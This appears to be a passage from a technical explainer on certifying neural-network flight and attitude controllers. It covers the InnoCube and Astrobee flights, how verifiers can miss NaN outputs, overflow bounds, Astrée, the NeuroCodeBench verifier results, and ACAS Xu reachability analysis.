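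Section 450.141, on computing systems, requires an operator to identify any software or data that could endanger the public, whether it works as intended, works incorrectly or stops working. The operator must then rate how critical each item is, write safety requirements for it and verify them by a method that suits the rating. A team independent of the developers must test the most critical items. The operator must also document the development process, and nobody may approve their own work.

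The section doesn't mention NaN or machine learning, but its wording fits neural networks well because "software or data" includes a file of weights as well as the code that reads it. It also doesn't prescribe a verification method, so an operator could propose a formal proof to support the independent tests. The FAA's advisory circular on the section describes one way to comply, but operators may propose others.

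Part 450 does not cover what a satellite does in orbit between launch and re-entry, and it does not set safety standards for people on board. Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating their safety until January 2028. NASA's own rules cover the safety of NASA crews.

### A learned attitude controller on InnoCube

Two teams flew neural controllers in space in 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram CubeSat that the University of Würzburg built with the Technical University of Berlin. InnoCube has three reaction wheels, and speeding up or slowing down a wheel turns the satellite in the direction opposite to the change in the wheel's spin.

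The network has 39 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, each a torque command for one wheel. The team trained it by trial and error in a simulator and uploaded its weights as a file of about 105 kilobytes. A 40-megahertz microcontroller runs it once a second, and each run takes 38 milliseconds. The weights stayed fixed in orbit, although the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) describes the satellite control as "self-learning".

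In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the network took 114 seconds to turn the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis and held it there for more than four and a half minutes, until the recording ended. In December, after further training on the ground, it came within one degree in all 13 manoeuvres across two longer runs. The satellite's conventional controller did so in 5 of 13, but its designers had only needed it to point within 17 degrees and had not tuned it for precision.

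The published manoeuvres add up to less than an hour. Even a full hour without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below three per hour. The flights also showed that the simulator was inaccurate. In one run of seven manoeuvres, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, which the simulator had not included. A proof based on the same model would have had the same inaccuracies, but it would have covered the cases between the tested ones, which ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) points out are left unchecked by random simulation.

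The team followed the ECSS handbook and built a safety cage, a module that ran in parallel with the controller and shut it off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. Limits on wheel speed and torque made such fast turning less likely. At its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute, the first wheel can turn a satellite from rest to only about 12 degrees per second. The wheel for the long axis has a lower limit of 700 revolutions per minute, but the satellite is easier to turn about that axis and can still reach about 24 degrees per second, so the separate check was necessary. Unsupervised runs could last no more than 15 minutes.

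After a shutdown, the satellite sends no commands to its actuators and tumbles until an operator intervenes. This is safe for InnoCube because solar panels on all four of its long sides let it gain energy even while tumbling. The cage never had to intervene.

Djebko and colleagues do not mention NaN, but one could persist in several places in the design. The satellite estimates its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings, so one NaN reading would make every later estimate NaN until somebody set a new starting attitude. The network also takes its last torque command as an input, so one NaN command would make the next one NaN too, even with healthy sensors. The activation function, SiLU, computes x/(1 + e^(−x)), which does not turn NaN into zero as the usual ReLU does. It also creates a NaN when x is minus infinity, because the formula becomes minus infinity divided by infinity.

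Whether the safety cage would detect a NaN in the turning rate depends on how the team wrote the comparison. The cage also receives the raw sensor data and wheel speeds, so it might detect the NaN's effects once the wheels responded.

The paper does not describe outside approval of the network. The German Space Agency managed the project, which had about €430,000 of federal funding, but the published safety decisions concern the satellite's own operation. For example, the limits on speed and torque became stricter shortly before the first test, and the operators recommended keeping the turning rate below 10 degrees per second. Djebko and colleagues list formal verification as future work to complement the safety cage.

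### Reinforcement learning on Astrobee

Five months earlier, on 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory had used a neural network to fly an Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot that moves around inside the International Space Station using electric fans. The network controlled both the robot's position and its attitude. Djebko and colleagues call their own flight the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based attitude controller, which is true only for satellites.

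The network described in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and six outputs, three for force and three for torque. The team trained it in 10,000 parallel simulations, gradually making the manoeuvres harder and varying the robot's mass. In simulation, the version that later flew came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target in about 92% of randomly chosen cases. A version trained without the gradual increase in difficulty succeeded in fewer than 10%.

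*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flight lasted about seven minutes and consisted of eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and tried to dock. The first attempt failed, possibly because the robot misjudged its position, though the data could not confirm this. When the position error exceeded a preset threshold, the software automatically returned control to Astrobee's conventional controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded.

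In this case, a run-time monitor and a backup controller successfully handled a neural controller's error in space, but the error was finite. If the robot's position had become NaN, the threshold test might have missed it, and even if the conventional controller had taken over, it would have received the same NaN.

NASA requires a ground check of any change to Astrobee's software before it runs on the station. Chapin and colleagues first tested their network in NASA's simulator and then on an identical robot that floated on air bearings over a granite table. The table allows movement in only two directions and rotation about one axis, so the network first controlled a real robot's full three-dimensional motion in orbit. They do not report a formal proof, and acknowledge that such controllers are hard to verify as rigorously as traditional ones.

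The controller failed in 8% of simulated cases. That rate would be unacceptable in an airliner, but it was acceptable here because the robot weighs about nine kilograms, moves slowly, and had a proven controller ready to take over.

### The same controller on a satellite and a capsule

Suppose a team wants to use one neural attitude controller on two NASA vehicles, an uncrewed science satellite and a crewed capsule. The satellite's software would normally be NASA Class B, and ECSS category B if losing control would end the mission. The customer can weigh the possible loss of the mission against the benefit of the new controller and accept the risk.

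Stopping the actuators would often be the right response to a NaN, but some satellites can't tumble as safely as InnoCube. Prokop's list of incidents includes Hitomi, a space telescope lost in 2016 after an error in computing its orientation, and the Orbiter SN3 space tug, which spun out of control in 2023, lost power and never recovered. Satellites like these need a backup controller that can at least point their solar panels at the Sun.

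The capsule's software would be in Class A and also subject to NASA's human-rating rules, NPR 8705.2C. As Prokop quotes them, the rules require the capsule to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe and without relying on emergency equipment. Its designers must prevent hazardous software behaviour, which explicitly includes wrong output. They must also give the capsule a way to limit the harm if such behaviour occurs, because for complex software it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". A proof that the network never produces NaN would therefore help with prevention but would not remove the need for a backup.

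The crew must be able to override the automation, unless switching to manual control would be catastrophic. During re-entry, the capsule has to keep its heat shield facing forward, and a crew under heavy deceleration may have only seconds to notice a wrong command. A backup would therefore have to take over automatically, and it could not depend on any value the NaN had corrupted.

| | Uncrewed satellite | Crewed capsule | Large airliner |
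|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the remaining risk | Customer or operator | Space agency | FAA or EASA |
| Software category | NASA Class B (C for a CubeSat); usually ECSS B | NASA Class A; ECSS A | DO-178C level A |
| Time to respond to a NaN | Often minutes or hours, if power lasts | Seconds during re-entry | Seconds near the ground |
| Safe response | Stop the actuators or point at the Sun | Switch to a backup that holds attitude | Switch to a backup that flies the aircraft |
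| Neural controllers so far | Flown as an experiment | No specific rules or ban | No published route at level A |

Software on an uncrewed vehicle can fall into NASA's Class A, which includes software that a crewed mission needs and that interacts directly with crewed systems, such as rendezvous and docking software. A fault in a cargo ship's attitude controller may threaten only the cargo for most of the flight, but a hard-over on the final approach to a space station could kill the station's crew. The developers have to meet the stricter requirements from the start, because the same software controls both phases.

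## Proving that the output is always a finite number

An engineer who has written NaN into a controller's requirements still needs a statement precise enough to prove. For a network with one output y, it could be:

if every input lies between −1 and 1, then y is finite and lies between −25 and 25.

The input domain is −1 to 1 because programs usually scale sensor readings before passing them to a network. Proving that the output is always finite is much easier than proving safe flight, but a verification tool can report the output as proved finite even for a network that returns only NaN.

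### How a NaN escapes a verifier

Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output, and report the property as proved if none exists. The engineer has to describe the forbidden outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that in VNN-LIB, the query language that most of these tools share, this means negating the property by hand. To prove that y is at most 3, an engineer would write:

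```
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 3.0))
```

Suppose the network returns NaN for every input. NaN > 3 is false, so no input satisfies all three lines, and the verifier reports success. The engineer's mistake was rewriting "not (y ≤ 3)" as "y > 3", which is not equivalent when y is NaN.

The language offers little help. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a precise definition for the first time. Comparisons now follow the rules of the number type that the query declares, so with 32-bit floating-point numbers the third line above is false for NaN, as IEEE 754 requires. The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not", no test for NaN, and no way to write NaN or infinity as a constant. It does have "not equal", and NaN is the only value that is not equal to itself, so an engineer can add it to the forbidden outputs:

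```
(assert (or (> Y[0] 3.0) (!= Y[0] Y[0])))
```

This works only if the verifier models floating-point numbers, and most do not. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NNV and several other well-known tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. Over the real numbers, "y is not equal to y" is never true, so such a tool would discard the extra condition and report success again. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a type, "real", that lets users explicitly permit this kind of analysis and accept that the result may be unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) objects to calling such verifiers sound, because they bound only the full-precision model.

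Verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. An ONNX file therefore does not specify which version of ReLU the flight code will use, or what that version does with a NaN. A working group has been developing a stricter subset of ONNX for safety-related systems since 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it had not announced a release date.

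Similar mistakes occur in C. One test program by Manino and colleagues contains an assertion of the form "not (y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0)", which holds if either output is NaN. An assertion should instead state what must be true:

```c
assert(y >= -25.0f && y <= 25.0f);
```

This fails for NaN and for both infinities, as it should.

### Bounding every layer

For a ReLU network, an engineer can prove finiteness without a verifier. Suppose that no input to a layer is larger than B in absolute value. Neuron i computes a weighted sum z_i, in which each product is at most B times the absolute value of its weight, so

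|z_i| ≤ B·Σ|w_ij| + |b_i|,

where the sum runs over all the inputs j. ReLU never increases the absolute value of a number. The largest of these bounds over all the neurons in the layer therefore serves as B for the next layer, and the engineer repeats the calculation up to the output.

The bound adds absolute values because the computer adds the products one at a time, and a partial sum can overflow even if positive and negative products cancel to leave a small final result. In binary16, 300 × 300 − 300 × 300 gave a NaN instead of 0. With B = 300 and weights of 300 and −300, the bound is 180,000, which exceeds the binary16 limit of 65,504, so the proof rightly fails.

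The formula so far assumes exact arithmetic. Let u be the largest relative error from rounding one result, which is 2^-24 in binary32 and 2^-11 in binary16. Murray shows that rounding can enlarge a sum of n products by at most a factor of (1 + u)^n, plus a tiny amount for results close to zero. Adding the bias rounds the result once more, so multiplying the bound by (1 + u)^(n+1) covers all the rounding error except that tiny amount, which is below 10^-43 for 50 products in binary32. This allowance holds for any order of addition, which matters because compilers and accelerators often change the order. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step.

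If these bounds stay below the largest finite number, no operation overflows, so the network cannot produce a NaN. A ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares with zero, so it can create a NaN only by subtracting infinity from infinity or multiplying 0 by infinity. If the inputs, weights and biases are all finite, the first infinity has to come from an overflow. How the programmer wrote ReLU then doesn't matter, because it never receives a NaN.

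The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 5 outputs. As an illustration, a network of this shape might have weights of at most 2 and biases and inputs of at most 1, all in absolute value. Each neuron in the first layer then adds five products of at most 2 and a bias of at most 1, so its sum is at most 11. In every later layer, a neuron adds 50 products and a bias, so the bound is 100 times the previous layer's bound, plus 1.

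| Layer | Largest possible absolute value | binary16 | binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1,101 | safe | safe |
| 3 | 110,101 | unproved | safe |
| 4 | 11,010,101 | unproved | safe |
| 5 | 1,101,010,101 | unproved | safe |
| 6 | 110,101,010,101 | unproved | safe |
| Output | about 1.1 × 10^13 | unproved | safe |

Rounding adds less than 0.002% to the binary32 bounds over the whole network. The resulting bound is 25 orders of magnitude below 3.4 × 10^38, the largest finite binary32 number, and the network could have twelve more layers of 50 neurons before the proof failed.

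In binary16, the proof fails at the third layer, but the network may never overflow, because the calculation assumes that every weight has the largest permitted size. The engineer can replace that assumption with the actual weights, which are known once training ends. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to no more than 4, the bounds are 5, 21, 85, 341, 1,365, 5,461 and 21,845. Rounding in binary16 raises the last bound to about 25,400, which still fits. Some accelerators multiply in binary16 but add in binary32, which keeps the partial sums from overflowing, but the final sum can still overflow when the chip stores it in binary16.

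Murray uses a more refined bound, which tracks the length of the input vector and the most that a layer's weights can stretch it. This stretching factor is hard to compute, and on Murray's networks simpler formulas overestimated it by 4 to 16 times per hidden layer, and by between 10^4 and 10^10 over the whole network. The proof for the worked example would still succeed in binary32 with such an overestimate, but in binary16 it could fail. Murray applied the overflow conditions to networks that classify images, handwriting and particle collisions, with up to twelve hidden layers, and they passed comfortably in binary32. Rocq has verified the mathematics but not the certifier that performs the checks, which is an ordinary Python program.

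The bound of 1.1 × 10^13 is too large to show that the command lies between −25 and 25 degrees, but a limiter can keep it in that range. The two-comparison limiter lets a NaN through but handles every other value correctly, so it completes the proof once somebody has shown that no NaN can reach it. The conversion to thousandths of a degree is then also safe, because its result never exceeds 25,000 in magnitude.

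### What happens without an input check

In the same example with B = 10^30, the bounds are about 10^31, 10^33, 10^35 and 10^37 for the first four layers and 10^39 for the fifth, which exceeds the largest binary32 number. This time the network can actually fail. If every input is 10^30 and every weight in the first five layers is 2, all the neurons in the fifth layer become infinity. A neuron in the sixth layer whose weights include both 2 and −2 then subtracts infinity from infinity and returns NaN.

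The network is unchanged, so its safety depends on something outside it keeping the inputs small. In this example, inputs up to about 3 × 10^25 are safe. No working sensor reports a value that large, but a driver that copies the wrong four bytes can pass the network almost any value, and flipping one exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

For the proof to hold, the program has to check each input immediately before it enters the network and accept it only if it is at least −1 and at most 1. This check excludes NaN, infinity and oversized numbers. If the program scales the readings after the check, the proof has to cover the scaling too. The developers also need to check that all the weights are finite. They can do this once, before flight, but that check won't detect memory that becomes corrupted later.

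Some controllers take part of their previous output as an input. The network on InnoCube, for example, uses its last torque command. The proof then has to proceed by induction over the control cycles. If the last command was within its limits, the inputs are within the domain, so the next command is finite and the limiter brings it within limits again. The first cycle needs a valid starting value. An engineer who verifies the network only as a function of its current inputs would leave out the induction.

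### Code around the network

A flight program also prepares the inputs and interprets the outputs, often with divisions, exponentials and inverse trigonometric functions. These can turn perfectly finite numbers into NaN:

| Code | Trouble in binary32 | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, exp(x_i)/Σexp(x_j) | A score above about 88.7 | Subtracting the largest score first |
| tanh as (exp(2x) − 1)/(exp(2x) + 1) | x above about 44.4 | A formula that avoids large exponentials |
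| Scaling, (x − mean)/spread | A spread of zero | A minimum spread |
| Unit vector, v divided by its length | A length of zero | A minimum length |
| Angle between unit vectors, arccos(a·b) | a·b slightly above 1 | Limiting a·b to between −1 and 1 |
| Square root or logarithm | A number slightly below zero | Proving that the number is positive |

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A network that recommends one of five turns might use it to assign each turn a probability. In binary32, exp(100) overflows to infinity, so a score of 100 gives infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. If every score is below −200, every exponential rounds to zero and the result is 0/0, which is also NaN. Three scores of 88 produce finite but wrong outputs, because each exponential is finite but their sum overflows to infinity, making all the probabilities 0.

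The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score from every score, which leaves the exact probabilities unchanged. No exponential is then larger than 1, and the largest score contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so the program never divides by zero or infinity. But the subtraction is safe only for finite scores, because infinity minus infinity is NaN, so the proof must first show that the network's scores are finite.

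The hyperbolic tangent stops the bounds from growing from layer to layer, because its values lie between −1 and 1, but computing it can produce a NaN. If the worked example used it instead of ReLU, no weighted sum would exceed 101, apart from rounding, which is well within the range of binary16. But the formula in the table, which is how Manino and colleagues define the function, gives NaN for inputs above about 44.4, or above about 5.5 in binary16. A good library function returns 1 for all these inputs, so the proof has to be about the code that the program calls.

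A spread of zero can come from the training data. If a sensor gave the same reading in every training flight, its stored spread is 0. During flight, the same reading then gives 0/0, which is NaN, and any other reading gives infinity. Some networks also rescale their values between layers by the spread of the current values, which gives 0/0 if all the values are equal. Rounding can also cause a NaN when the spread is computed as the square root of a difference, because it can make that difference slightly negative.

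The computed length of a vector can be zero even if the vector is not. If its components are around 10^-24, their squares are too small for binary32 and round to zero, and dividing the vector by its computed length gives infinity. If the components are around 10^20, their squares overflow, so the computed length is infinity and the normalized vector is zero.

A satellite can compute its pointing error as the angle between its current direction and the target direction, using the arccosine of the dot product of these unit vectors. When the directions nearly coincide, the product should be just under 1, but rounding can make it 1.0000001, and the arccosine of that is NaN. The controller is therefore most likely to fail when the satellite is almost on target. Limiting the product to between −1 and 1 prevents this, provided that both vectors are finite. If either contains a NaN, a limiter made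 of fmin and fmax would replace the resulting NaN product with 1 or −1 and so report an angle of 0 or 180 degrees.

Each piece of code thus needs its own statement of what it accepts and what it returns. The proof covers the whole path from the sensor to the actuator only if every output a piece can return is one the next piece accepts. An engineer can check a few pieces by hand, but flight software has many thousands of lines, and checking them all requires automatic tools.

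### Abstract interpretation and Astrée

The layer bounds in the table are a small example of abstract interpretation, a method that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. In the simplest form, an analysis tool assigns an interval to each variable. If x lies between 2 and 3 and y between −1 and 1, then x/y may divide by zero, and the tool raises an alarm. If the tool raises no alarm, no allowed input can cause any of the errors it checks for. To stay sound, the tool must allow for rounding in its own calculations. Monniaux describes the usual technique, which is to round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up.

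Variables that carry over from one cycle to the next are harder to bound. For the filter y = 0.9y + 0.1x, with x between −180 and 180, the tool has to find an interval that y never leaves. The interval from −180 to 180, widened slightly to allow for rounding, works because 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 180 = 180. An integrator without a limit has no such interval, so the tool correctly raises an alarm.

Interval analysis can also raise false alarms on harmless code. For example, a filter might compute its next value as 1.5 times the last one, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus the new input. A disturbance in this filter shrinks by about a sixth per cycle. But interval analysis ignores the relation between the two earlier values, so it allows for them having opposite signs. Its bound nearly doubles every cycle, and it soon reports an overflow that cannot happen. Control software contains many filters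 like this, so a useful tool needs special methods for them.

Astrée, a tool from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, checks C programs for run-time errors, including invalid operations, overflows and divisions by zero. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 it proved automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. Analysing the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The developers then extended Astrée to the A380, and Airbus began using it at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft's first flight.

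The main drawback of such a tool is having to deal with false alarms. Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the first analysis produces few of them, but that the number must be reduced to zero for safety and industrial reasons. Even one unexplained alarm means the tool has not proved the program free of errors.

An alarm that looks false may also be real. Monniaux describes a short function, adapted from a real critical system, that brings any angle into the range from −180 to 180 degrees. Astrée could not confirm the range because it calculated a lower limit slightly below −180. After failing to prove the function correct, Monniaux looked for a counterexample and found one at the largest 64-bit floating-point number below 180, for which some compiled versions return about −180.00000000000003. If the program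 uses this result to look up a value in a table, it may read the memory just before the table, which can contain anything, including a NaN. Testers had tried 180 and values slightly below and above it, but not this one. Monniaux estimates that in single precision, a system running at 100 cycles per second would hit the fault twice a day.

The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. Its page *Fast and sound static analysis* lists Airbus as a user since 2003 and Bosch's steering division since 2018. The page also reports that in 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that Astrée met NIST's criteria for sound analysis.

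The published Airbus results concern conventional control code, but interval analysis also suits a neural network converted to C, because the code is a few loops over arrays. If the tool keeps a single interval for all the weights of a layer, it computes the same bounds as the worked example, which used only the largest weight. For binary32, these bounds are tight enough to prove that the output is finite. As with the input check, compiler options such as -ffast-math have to stay off.

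### Model checkers and NeuroCodeBench 2.0

Bounded model checking is more precise. The tool translates the program, with its loops run for a fixed number of iterations, into a logical formula that has a solution if and only if some input violates an assertion. The formula represents floating-point numbers bit by bit, so it handles rounding, infinity and NaN as the computer does. Most networks have loops of fixed length, so the limit on iterations is not a problem for them. The difficulty is the size of the formula, because every multiplication and addition adds a small arithmetic circuit to it, and the worked example needs 13,000 multiplications and about as many additions.

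Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, several of them bounded model checkers, on their benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0. It consists of 912 C programs, from single mathematical functions to complete networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program contains an assertion that either always holds ("safe") or fails for some input ("unsafe"). For functions of one variable, the team established the right answer by trying every 32-bit input. Other programs were built to have a known answer, and for some the team relied on the verdicts of earlier verifiers. The team used the 2024 versions of the verifiers and allowed each 15 minutes of processor time per program.

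On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
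| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

A wrong "safe" verdict is worse than a wrong "unsafe" one because it can put a faulty controller into the air, while a wrong "unsafe" wastes an engineer's time. Only PeSCo wrongly called programs safe, in 10 of its 34 "safe" verdicts. The absence of such errors from the other tools is limited evidence of their reliability, since about half the programs are safe and random verdicts would often be correct. DIVINE's record also rests on only nine verdicts.

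Success depended heavily on size. The average verifier solved 42% of the programs with a single layer of 2 to 10 values, but fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. The hardest categories were the closest to real controllers. CBMC gave correct verdicts on 80 of the 296 programs in one category, which includes networks trained to fly in formation and to dock with a spacecraft. No other tool solved any programs in that category. No tool solved any of the 35 programs in another category, which includes a network that models ground collision avoidance in F-16 fighters. In a family of small two-layer networks, ESBMC did not prove any network with more than four neurons per layer safe.

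Many of the failures involved functions such as exp and tanh, whose code is in a separate library. When given that code, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes, but CPAchecker and PeSCo reached more verdicts, most of them wrong.

Newer versions of ESBMC have not improved steadily. The 2024 version solved 162 programs, the 2025 version solved 231 but made ten mistakes, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes. An earlier version had given 295 wrong verdicts because of a programming error in one of its algorithms, and nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. Manino and colleagues work on ESBMC themselves, which makes this admission more credible. The error shows that a tool can give wrong verdicts even when the method it implements is sound.

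Finiteness can still be proved despite these figures, since most of the benchmark's assertions concern finer properties, such as whether a function ever decreases or how closely a network follows a curve. The layer bounds are enough to prove that a ReLU network's output is finite, and a short program can calculate them in well under a second. Model checkers are better suited to small pieces of surrounding code, such as a limiter or a softmax over five scores, where they have a reasonable chance of finishing. Given the mistakes recorded in the table, a "safe" verdict is worth confirming with a second tool or by hand.

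For a function of one binary32 number, such as tanh or a limiter, trying every input is simpler and stronger than any of these tools. At 100,000 evaluations per second, a flight computer can test all 4.3 billion inputs, including every NaN, in about 12 hours. The test runs the compiled code on the actual processor, so it also detects whether the compiler has replaced a comparison with a minimum instruction.

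## Proving that the vehicle flies safely

An elevator command of −10 degrees can cause an aircraft near the ground to hit terrain, even though the command is finite and within limits. A safety proof must therefore cover how commands affect the vehicle. Researchers began with the easier problem of proving properties of the network alone. Their oldest test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks replace a large set of tables.

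### Proofs about the network alone

The ACAS Xu tables give the best advisory for each combination of seven quantities. According to Clavière and colleagues, two of these quantities determine which of 45 networks the system uses. They are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is divided into nine ranges. The other five quantities are the network's inputs. The network gives each of the five possible advisories a score, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

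Cordeiro and colleagues describe a requirement that the system's engineers wrote, known as Property 3. If the intruder (the other aircraft) is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", which means flying straight on. In numbers, the property covers these inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
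| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | 3.10 to 3.14 radians (almost opposite) |
| Aircraft's speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

For every input in these ranges, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

To prove such a property, a solver looks for a counterexample. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, could do this quickly if a network contained only weighted sums. ReLU is nonlinear, but it consists of two linear cases, called active (positive input) and inactive (negative input). A solver can therefore split the problem into cases and apply simplex to each.

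Take the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −5 and 5, and suppose that an engineer wants to prove y ≤ 6. Interval analysis bounds each ReLU by 5 and their sum by 10, so it fails. Splitting succeeds:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Condition on x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | x, at most 5 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | −x, at most 5 |
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 |
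| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

No case allows y to exceed 6, so the property holds. But n ReLUs can produce 2^n cases, so each ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, can produce about 2 × 10^90 cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these splits. Its solver lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a ReLU only occasionally. Earlier tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The team used Reluplex to prove that the ACAS Xu networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't change the output advisory.

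Many later verifiers bound every neuron's value before they split the problem into cases. If a neuron's weighted sum must lie between 3 and 7, its ReLU is always active and needs no split. The verifiers then divide the remaining problem into smaller pieces until the bounds settle each one. ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark for these tools.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

In Property 3, the aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The controller runs once a second, and new advice takes effect only at the end of the period, when it is too late to turn. A network could therefore satisfy Property 3 without preventing any of the collisions it covers.

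A sequence of individually reasonable decisions can also be dangerous. If a network alternated between advising a left turn and a right turn every second, the aircraft would fly roughly straight on, even though the network never advised "clear of conflict". Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a reversal of this kind in VerticalCAS, a related family of networks that tells pilots to climb or descend. The network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at 1,500 or more, and six seconds later the aircraft had a near mid-air collision.

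Engineers think in feet and degrees, but a network usually receives scaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. If the verification query and the flight program scale a distance differently, the proof covers the wrong region of inputs.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis avoids these problems by following the whole closed loop. It computes a set that contains every state the vehicle can enter, and checks that this set includes no unsafe state. The procedure that Clavière and colleagues developed for ACAS Xu works like this:

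1. Start with a box of states, meaning one interval for each variable.
2. Compute bounds on the network's scores over the box, and list every advisory that could have the lowest score.
3. Enclose all the states that the vehicle can pass through during the current period, using its differential equation and the command in force.
4. Check that this enclosure doesn't touch the unsafe set.
5. Take the box of states at the end of the period, and repeat the procedure for each advisory on the list.

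The enclosure in step 3 has to cover the time between samples. In the test case, two aircraft can approach each other at 1,300 feet per second, and coming within 500 feet counts as a collision. The intruder could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two samples, so an analysis that checked only whole seconds could miss a collision.

With five possible advisories in each of 20 periods, there could be 95 trillion sequences. The procedure therefore merges neighbouring boxes that have the same command into a larger one, which saves time but makes the result less precise.

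Clavière and colleagues also simplified the encounter by assuming that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, and that the intruder never turns. An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 boxes and split any box they could not prove safe into eight smaller ones, up to twice. After about 12 days on a 24-core computer, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The remaining 9.7% may contain real collisions, false alarms or both. Coverage was lowest, at about 75%, for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

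### How over-approximation grows

False alarms arise because each step adds states that the vehicle cannot reach, and the next step treats them as reachable. The toy aircraft from the ten-cycle trace shows the effect. Without its integral term, the controller computes u = 2(5 − pitch), and the pitch changes by 0.1u per cycle. Suppose the pitch starts between 0 and 1 degree.

Interval analysis bounds u between 8 and 10, so the pitch rises by 0.8 to 1.0 degrees. It adds the smallest rise to the lowest pitch and the largest rise to the highest pitch, giving a range of 0.8 to 2.0 degrees. But the lowest pitch actually gets the largest rise and the highest pitch the smallest, so the true range is 1.0 to 1.8 degrees.

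| After cycle | True range of pitch | Range from interval analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 to 1.80 | 0.80 to 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 to 2.44 | 1.40 to 2.84 |
| 5 | 3.36 to 3.69 | 2.28 to 4.77 |
| 10 | 4.46 to 4.57 | 1.42 to 7.61 |
| 20 | 4.94 to 4.95 | −14.22 to 24.12 |

The true range shrinks by a fifth in every cycle, while the computed range grows by a fifth. If the pitch must stay below 10 degrees, the proof fails in cycle 13, although the controller is safe.

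Splitting the starting range into pieces helps. A piece 0.01 degrees wide grows to only 0.38 degrees after 20 cycles, so a hundred pieces would be enough here. But a hundred pieces in each of six dimensions would make a trillion boxes.

Tracking how the command depends on the state usually works better. If the tool bounds u to within 0.05 degrees of 10 − 2 × pitch, the computed width shrinks by a fifth per cycle and then grows by 0.01, so it settles at 0.05 degrees. For this reason, modern tools bound a network by linear functions or more flexible shapes.

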